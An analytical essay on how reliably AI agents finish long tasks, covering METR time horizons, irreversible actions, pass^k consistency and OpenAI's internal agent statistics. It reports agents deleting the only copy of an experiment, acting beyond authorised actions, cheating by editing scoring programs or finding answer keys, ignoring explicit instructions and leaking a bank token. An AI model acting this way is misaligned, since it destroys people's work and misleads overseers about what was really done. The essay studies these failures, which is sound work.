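An agent that notices a failing test may still not know why the test fails. In about a quarter of the failed coding runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents wasted after they could no longer recover. Successful repairs took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took 12. An agent that has been fixing something for a long time should probably question its diagnosis.

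The early errors that do so much damage are also the hardest to find. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a program that diagnoses failed coding runs. The program correctly located 54% to 57% of the errors in the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. When it chose the wrong step, its choice was too late 81% of the time, by an average of 14.5 steps. If an error occurs at step 3 and the harness restores the agent to step 17, the agent still has the error.

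General-purpose models also struggle to find the first mistake in a failed run. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best scores for naming the exact step were 26.8% of runs on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best scores to about half.

The same researchers trained a small model called Scout on runs with labelled mistakes, and it located mistakes better than the much larger models. When Scout chose the best of several finished attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software test SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence that developers can improve checking without changing the agent.

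Choosing among finished attempts differs from repairing a run in progress because it works only if the other attempts can be thrown away. A coding agent can make five attempts in separate copies of a repository and delete four, but an office agent that sends a client five different letters can't take any of them back.

### Payments, messages and deletions

Restoring a saved copy changes only what the copy contains. A harness can return an agent to the moment before it made a payment, but this doesn't bring the money back. The restored agent may also have no record of the payment and pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a study that produced double payments this way. Restoring a copy doesn't undo a sent message either, and the recipient may already have acted on it. A deleted file can be recovered only if another copy exists.

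The agent can sometimes make up for an action it cannot undo by taking another, such as requesting a refund or sending a client a corrected letter. But the other party may refuse the refund, and the client will still have read the first letter.

An agent may not know whether its action took effect. Suppose it asks a bank to transfer $1,200, and the bank does so, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. To the agent, this looks the same as a request that never reached the bank, so it risks paying twice if it retries and not paying at all if it doesn't.

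*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this situation with tasks involving payments, messages, databases and other business software. Each task was run with and without a lost confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the runs in which the confirmation arrived. In only 46.7% of those cases, the agent also completed the matching run in which the confirmation was lost. When the harness repeated any request that returned an error, 53% of the runs with a lost confirmation produced a duplicate payment, message or other change.

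The main experiment used two small Llama models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap with commercial models. Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues report that in another benchmark, LIMBO, frontier models duplicated a change still in progress, or a request that reached them twice, in 56% to 74% of episodes.

Software engineers already have a good remedy, the idempotency key. It is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request, so that a server receiving the same label twice carries out the request only once. In *UndoBench*, adding keys raised the recovery rate from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers, though keys couldn't prevent duplicates on services that ignored them. Unlike an ordinary program, a language model may word its second request differently, and a key calculated from the wording will then no longer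 match. The harness therefore has to keep the original key for the retry.

Another remedy is to hold outgoing payments and messages in a queue until a check has passed. In the small model above, this lowers b by giving the agent more time to find an error before it becomes irreversible. It works for a monthly batch of invoices, but less well when the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

Agents also need to recognise which actions need this extra care. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

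### Staying within permission

That agent had a legitimate goal but no permission to delete other people's work. Wang and colleagues include this distinction in their definition of a task, which has a goal G and a set A of authorised actions. A run completes the task if G holds at the end. It complies with policy only if every action also belongs to A and the run changes nothing that the task forbids changing.

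Staying within A is part of execution because the job includes acting only with permission. A person who asks an agent to find a repository expects it to read pages and send a message, and she can check those steps for errors, but she wouldn't think to check whether it had renamed an account. If Alex Turner had answered the question and the agent had started the server, a test that checked only for a running server would have passed the run despite the false name left in the company's directory. Changing the name back would repair the directory, but the agent would still have acted without permission.

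Better problem-solving doesn't necessarily help here. When the approved route is blocked, a weak agent may get stuck, while a strong one may find another route that nobody approved. Sometimes the agent should stop and ask. Wang and colleagues count a permitted stop as a safe ending, but a developer who rewards only finished tasks will teach agents to avoid stopping.

The harness can enforce some limits without relying on the agent's judgement. If the agent in the simulated company had used an ordinary account, the chat software could have blocked it from opening the administration page. A blocked action leaves no damage to undo. But someone has to work out in advance which actions the job requires, and an agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong one.

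## How long a task agents can finish, and how consistently

An employer deciding what to hand over to an agent wants to know how big a job it can finish, and how often. METR, whose data Ord used for his half-life, measures a job by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, suggested an early form of the execution claim, that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step.

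### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

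METR measures the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If three people take one, two and four hours, METR multiplies these numbers to get eight and takes the cube root, which gives two hours. A very slow person affects this figure less than they would affect an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

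The model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. For a task of length t,

success rate = σ(β × (log₂ T₅₀ − log₂ t)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. When t equals T₅₀, the bracket is zero and the success rate is one half. The logarithms mean that each doubling of a task's length has the same effect on the bracket, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

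### What a four-hour horizon doesn't mean

An agent with a four-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks that take people four hours, so the figure doesn't mean that someone can safely leave it alone for that long. The agent itself usually takes less time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

The people METR times are also new to the project, so an employee who already knows the software might finish a "four-hour" task much sooner. At the accountancy firm, a task that takes an outsider all morning might take Maria 20 minutes, so an agent with a four-hour horizon could not replace four hours of her work.

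METR's original tasks are tidier than most office work because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

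METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it up. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By this standard, the running sum of Sinha and colleagues isn't long, because several people could each add up part of the list. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Such tasks are closer to real work, but METR's time horizon doesn't separate failures of planning from failures of execution.

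Agents can also finish some tasks far longer than their measured horizon. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would each take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' horizons would suggest. Both projects have unusually precise specifications, which probably helped.

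### From minutes to a working week

METR (2026) published revised estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The table shows some of them, followed by a later value for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took from METR's website.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
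| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error that had affected its measurements, so the January values are no longer exact. The growth is far larger than any such correction, but so is the uncertainty about the most recent model. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the point where success falls to 50%. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results gave only a weak upper bound on its horizon. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos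 Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

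The working-week figure is best treated as approximate, because it is round and comes through two news reports. A rise from 12 hours in February to 40 hours when Astra came out in September would mean the horizon doubled about every four months, which fits the earlier series. But this is weak confirmation, because the February horizon could have been anywhere from five to 66 hours.

The growth rate has also depended on the period. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In the January estimates, it doubled every 131 days measured from 2023 and every 89 days measured from 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than 89, but this doesn't show that progress has slowed since January, because METR has changed the tasks. With the older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days, so changing the tasks can produce a difference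 this large.

### How the tasks and human times affect the result

The January revision shows how much the choice of tasks can affect an individual model's measured horizon. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, removing some and rewriting others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

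*How to game the METR plot* criticises the older collection for having only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models, so that solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or involved training machine learning models, and developers already had reasons to train for both. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon without making the model much better at other long work. The larger collection reduces the effect of each task but doesn't solve the problem of targeted training.

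Human completion times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with uncertainty in these times included, which widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. METR's method also ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes the task look quicker than it is. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's use of people who are new to the project creates a bias in the opposite direction.

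The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that lengthens or shortens every task by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every task really took people twice as long as METR recorded, horizons of one, two and four hours would become two, four and eight, still doubling each time. The trend would change only if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler notes that this could happen if METR's best people did the hardest tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. In that case, the long tasks would take an average expert longer than METR recorded, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

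Even if human times were measured perfectly, equal steps on the chart might not be equally hard for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range the relation is close to a straight line. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably explains some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025, but not the later growth, because those models were already past 30 minutes.

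### How to count an agent that cheats

An agent can pass an automatic test without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key or editing the program that scores it. METR searches the runs for this kind of cheating, both automatically and by hand, and several people review suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores.

How evaluators count cheating can change the horizon a great deal. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of about eight hours. It completes 40 without cheating, fails 40 and passes 20 by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating attempts count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% (40 out of 80) if they are left out.

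Suppose that success declines with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, for which β was about 0.4. Near the middle of the curve, a change of ten percentage points in the success rate doubles or halves the horizon. The same 100 runs then give a horizon of 16 hours if cheats count as successes, eight hours if METR excludes them and four hours if they count as failures. This example is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any model that cheats often on long tasks.

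Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have completed those tasks as often as the rest. Counting them as failures assumes it would have completed none, which probably understates its ability, since a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done. But an employer has good reason to count them as failures, because an agent that edited the test hasn't delivered any work.

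### Tasks that need judgement

The tasks METR added in November include some with no automatic check. METR chose them to find out how close AI is to doing AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running as well as running them.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, describes two of these judgement tasks. In one, models had to design a new test of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

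A program can check only part of a test's design, as with a business plan. It can confirm that the test runs and produces a score, but not that it measures anything important. The designer has to anticipate what the results would mean and whether another explanation would fit them just as well. An agent can carry out every step of building the test correctly and still produce one that nobody needs. It has then completed its plan but failed at choosing what to build, or at recognising that the result was no good. Fable 5.2 failed in this way with Mollick's poetry course.

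The results have improved, though accounts differ on how much. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". According to the headline summary of Faisal's article, no model clears it. Perhaps the best designs meet METR's minimum standard but are not good enough for its staff to use. Either way, a model near the bar is still far from producing good designs regularly.

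METR's researchers are also demanding judges of this task because they know which tests already exist and which questions they want answered. Much of that knowledge may not be in the instructions. Giving outside experts the same instructions and counting how many of their designs the researchers found useful would help show how much of the gap is due to poor judgement.

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported a related gap: its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. People disagree about how to interpret this gap, and the evidence so far doesn't settle the question. If models' judgement lags their coding by a fixed time, they will reach each level a year or two later than in coding. If training on checkable answers doesn't improve judgement much, the gap will widen. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A few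 scores from expert reviewers are much less precise than a thousand automatically scored runs, and a time horizon can't be calculated if no model gets near a 50% success rate.

### Half the time, or four times in five

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task and the same for every task, as in Ord's original model, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. The values below for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the discussion forum LessWrong. All four pairs of 50% and 80% horizons predate the January revision.

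| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant risk | 80% horizon, measured | Ratio of measured horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ widely in how hard they are for a model. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 1,600 minutes, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 100 minutes. At 300 minutes, the agent completes 88% of the easy tasks and 12.5% of the hard ones, or about 50% overall. At 67 minutes, it completes 97% of the easy tasks and 63% of the hard ones, or about 80% overall. The ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length is therefore 0.22, whereas it would be 0.32 for either group alone. A greater difference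 between easy and hard tasks would lower the ratio further.

On this view, Opus 4.5 could do some tasks that take people a day but still failed some that take half an hour. An employer would need to know the kind of task as well as its length. Some of the short failures may come from flaws in the tests, since METR has had to remove or repair tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. If tasks between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult, as Fithian's result suggests, a model's success rate changes little over that range, and a small error in the curve can greatly change an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

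METR says the 50% and 80% horizons show very similar trends over its whole series, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, however, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold while the 80% horizon didn't quite double. This suggests that longer horizons may not automatically bring reliability, but the comparison covers only four models, and their confidence intervals are wide.

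METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and Ord considers that horizon very uncertain. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Until someone measures it, a 50% horizon of several hours is no evidence that a model does short tasks almost perfectly.

### Succeeding every time

A success rate averaged over many tasks doesn't tell an employer whether an agent that completed a job on Monday will complete the same job on Tuesday. One measure of this is pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k repeated attempts. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* contrasts it with pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts and is much easier to score well on. If there are N tasks and the agent has a probability pᵢ of completing task i, then

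pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_N^k) / N,

provided that the attempts are independent.

Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their attempts. The first always succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 30. The second has a 70% chance of succeeding on each task.

| Agent | Average success | All three attempts | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the same tasks every time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
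| Fails at random | 70% | 34% | 97% |

Which agent is more useful depends on how easily someone can check the work. A programmer with a good test suite would rather have the agent that fails at random, because she can run it three times and keep a version that passes. For letters to clients, the agent that always fails on the same kinds of letters is better, because once the firm has learned which kinds those are, people can write them and leave the rest to the agent. If the agent failed at random, somebody would have to read every letter.

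Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. METR looked at tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon on the older tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of these tasks, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded every time or failed every time on only about 3% of them. Its chance of success therefore varies widely between tasks, which agrees with the low ratios between the 80% and 50% horizons.

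These figures also allow a rough estimate of pass^3. If GPT-5 had an even chance on the tasks with mixed results, it would succeed three times in a row on about 38% of all the tasks (a third, plus an eighth of another third). An agent with the same average of about 50%, but an even chance on every task, would do so on only 12.5%. GPT-5 was therefore much more consistent than such an agent, but partly because it failed some tasks every time.

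The usual way to estimate pass^k from a small number of runs is to take every possible set of k runs and calculate the share in which all k succeeded. If an agent completes a task in four out of six runs, four of the 20 possible sets of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20%. Cubing the success rate of 4/6 gives 30%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

The two measures are also related. If an agent's failures are random, it will succeed three times in a row about half the time on tasks at its 80% horizon, since 0.8³ is 0.51. An employer who needs an agent to get a weekly job right three weeks in a row should therefore look at the 80% horizon, and still expect at least one failure about half the time.

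### Everyday errands

METR's tasks are mostly technical. ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests whether agents can manage an ordinary person's everyday affairs. Researchers from The OpenClaw Foundation, the University of California, Berkeley, and several companies based it on more than ten million anonymised interactions with agents. The agents work with emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date, and also encounter phishing messages. Each agent gets three attempts at each task under identical conditions.

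UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. If Astra completed about two-thirds of its attempts, this share, called pass^3, could have been anything from 30%, if it failed at random, to 67%, if it always failed the same tasks. A result below half means that many of its failures were on tasks it completed in other attempts.

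Many errors involved things a user would expect an assistant to notice without being told. Agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. In another task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. When handling records about a laptop handover, they failed to recognise and hide a confidential bank token in 18.6% of attempts.

The school pickup and the bank token probably need different remedies. Agents missed the pickup 79.5% of the time, so running the agent again or taking a vote would mostly repeat the mistake. The firm or the user would have to add a rule, such as checking the family calendar before accepting a meeting. The agents usually hid the token, so a second check might catch many of the leaks. But a user who ran each job only once would have a 46% chance of at least one leak in three such jobs, if the failures were independent.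 Both percentages combine several agents, and some may do much better than others.

The agent broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts, and in about 10% of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result. An employer who looks only at finished work would count that 10% as successes.

The harness also affected the results. Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more, but the harness made a bigger difference for more powerful models. The researchers didn't test the harnesses inside consumer products such as Claude Duet, so their users may get better or worse results.

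Three attempts can expose an unreliable agent, but passing all three doesn't establish reliability, because an agent that fails one time in ten will still do so 73% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time on a particular job, a firm would need to see about 300 successful runs in a row. That many runs is practical for filling in a form on a test website, but hardly anyone will do them for a task that takes a person a week and needs an expert to judge each result.

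## What agents finish alone in real organisations

A company whose staff use agents all day accumulates thousands of runs on real work without setting up a test. OpenAI summarised its own records twice in 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6) and its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18). The tasks come from people the company calls researchers, a broad term that includes staff who build infrastructure or manage projects.

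### Nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks

Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Among tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates and the task lengths are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of its staff's sessions, and included only tasks whose actual outcome it could determine. That probably favours work with a clear result, such as a program that runs, over work whose success is open to debate. Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for November, so the rates in the two reports aren't strictly comparable.

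Success varied greatly by type of work. Three of the table's rates come from OpenAI's summary and two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
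| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

How easily an agent can check its work doesn't explain these figures very well. The lowest rate is for code, even though code is easier to test than most things, and agents did well at communication, which has few exact rules. Perhaps the coding tasks were longer, or the code had to work with a large existing system that no test fully covers. A classifier can also confirm that an agent wrote a summary more easily than it can confirm that the summary was good.

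The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. If the risk of failure per hour were constant and the same for every task, an agent that completed 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 21% of six-hour ones. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the longer group. By contrast, their completion rate for monitoring is more than three times their rate for the kind of coding work they complete least often.

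### Did the agents improve, or did people delegate better?

OpenAI warned that its researchers had changed which tasks they gave to agents. Researchers who learn that agents are good at monitoring and bad at serving code will give them more monitoring, so the agents' average performance will rise even if the agents stay the same.

Suppose agents complete 70% of one kind of task and 15% of another, and never improve. If researchers hand over 15 tasks of the first kind and 85 of the second, agents complete about 23% of them. If researchers later hand over 56 and 44, agents complete about 46%. In this invented case, better delegation could explain the whole rise, but only if researchers almost quadrupled the share of easier tasks in seven months.

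The bias could also run in the opposite direction. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If they kept delegating easy tasks but added harder ones as their trust grew, the average would understate how much the agents had improved. Agents also got much better during 2026 on fixed sets of tasks, where nobody could choose what to delegate. A good part of the rise is probably real, but the doubling doesn't measure how much better the models became.

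### What people still did

The September report also found that, in the preceding six months, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents complete 60% of such tasks when people can step in, and half of those successes involve help, they complete 30% alone.

Agents might have completed some of the other 30% without help. A researcher who sees an agent going the wrong way may correct it immediately, even if the agent would have noticed the problem itself ten minutes later, and the task then doesn't count as unassisted. An intervention may also be a single sentence, so an agent that needs one can still save a person most of a day.

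Work that only looks finished is the bigger worry for anyone leaving an agent unsupervised. TechRadar reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix. Researchers told OpenAI that agents were weak in research judgement, software quality, planning experiments and producing reliable results. Some complained of "AI slop", poor machine-made work that needs close review before anyone runs it on a larger scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

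The complaint about planning experiments fits the results of planning tests, where agents did best when they were given a list of moves and the goal. A researcher planning an experiment has to decide what would count as an answer, which possible explanations to rule out, and how much computing power the question is worth. As of August, high-level planning made up a very small part of the text OpenAI's agents produced. This could mean that agents plan badly or that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

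OpenAI also asked researchers who had come up with the ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all the central ideas they named, though models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

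These are recollections from a few employees, and credit for an idea is hard to divide even between two people. Still, the change from one model to the next suggests that the boundary between human ideas and machine execution is less fixed than the September report implied.

### Two research papers, both rejected

At OpenAI, people can fix a bad plan before much is lost. Kirgis and colleagues, a team based mainly at Princeton, gave agents whole research projects in July 2026 to find out what happens when people don't step in. They describe the results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

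Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, in which agents tried to answer the main questions addressed by two unpublished AI papers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or looked them up. The papers' authors wrote down the questions, and the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

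The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half their budget unspent, although they could see how much remained and had instructions to use it.

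The agents' response to criticism matters most for the claim that planning and self-verification are enough. Their AI review tools found many of the faults in their drafts that human experts later found. But the agents added caveats to their existing results and kept going in the same unpromising direction instead of running a better experiment. A more accurate checker would have produced longer lists of caveats. To fix this problem, the agents would have to treat serious criticism as a reason to change the plan.

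Besides lacking research judgement, the agents in the two projects failed to follow plain instructions. They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. Following these rules doesn't require research judgement, so better judgement alone wouldn't have fixed this problem.

The verdicts are less certain because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. These problems don't affect the evidence in the logs that the agents left money unspent and broke the rules. Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.8, and these might do better.

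### An operating system in eight days

Anthropic reported a much more successful long project in November. One of its engineers asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The operating system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, an installer, windows, a login screen, permanent file storage, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network.

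Building the operating system took longer than the six days the research agents had, so a week-long run isn't in itself too long for agents. It helped that operating systems are among the best-documented kinds of software, and that the agents didn't have to decide whether building one was a good idea. They also got constant feedback. An agent can check whether the machine starts, then save a file, restart and look for the file. If the keyboard driver is broken, typing produces nothing. Most mistakes of this kind show up within minutes, while the agent can still fix them, and it can undo a bad change by restoring the previous version of the code.

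Some faults in an operating system are harder to notice. A system can start up correctly and still let an intruder past the login screen, or have a disk driver that loses data once a month. Faults like these may be acceptable in a prototype but not in a bank's computers.

The comparison with the rejected papers is also imperfect because Fable 5.2 is a later and stronger model than Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports no review of the code or design by hostile experts, and it chose which experiment to announce shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public. The project is good evidence that agents can sometimes keep a large piece of software work going for eight days, but it doesn't provide a success rate, and customers would want to know if ten earlier attempts had failed.

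### Do benchmarks exaggerate?

Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what agents can do at work. He compares the lengths of tasks that agents complete with 80% success. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. On real tasks reported by OpenAI and Google, he finds that agents reach only about 16 minutes and nine minutes, respectively.

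The OpenAI figure is generous because Naam raised it to allow for researchers who gave agents unclear or impossible tasks, and for faults in the agents' tools. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon, and it covers only one period.

To estimate what METR's chart would imply for newer models, Naam uses a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results in one score. The 80% horizon has about doubled with each five-point rise in the index. This gives estimates of roughly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, 41 times the Google figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

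The forecasters knew of one explanation for part of this gap. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the code might need only a tenth as long. If OpenAI's estimates describe people who already know the work, a nine-hour METR task might count as less than an hour's work at OpenAI. A factor of ten would reduce Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. But ten is the high end of the estimate, and with a factor of three, agents at OpenAI would still be doing 11 times worse than the chart implies.

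Another reply is that exponential growth makes large gaps short-lived. If the length of task agents can do at work doubled every 3.6 months, as it recently has on METR's tasks, they would close a 33-fold gap, about five doublings, in a year and a half. Naam's answer, the most important part of his case, is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. That would mean the gap is growing, which a fixed difference between experts and newcomers can't explain.

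OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. We assume each group of tasks sits at the midpoint of its range on a log scale, which is about 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two rates then gives a horizon for that month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
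| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is still very fast, though slower than the 3.8-fold growth implied by a doubling time of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam's conclusion therefore depends a good deal on the success rate he chose. At 50%, the same data could support the view that work is following the benchmarks fairly closely.

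The 80% figures are very rough, because they extend a curve fitted to two points down to tasks a tenth as long as the shortest in the data. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he made an adjustment that this calculation leaves out. But an 80% horizon may well stay short at work, as it did on METR's tasks, because some kinds of task are much harder for agents than others. If agents nearly always fail at a quarter of the tasks people give them, their average success rate can't get much above 75% at any task length, however good they become at the rest.

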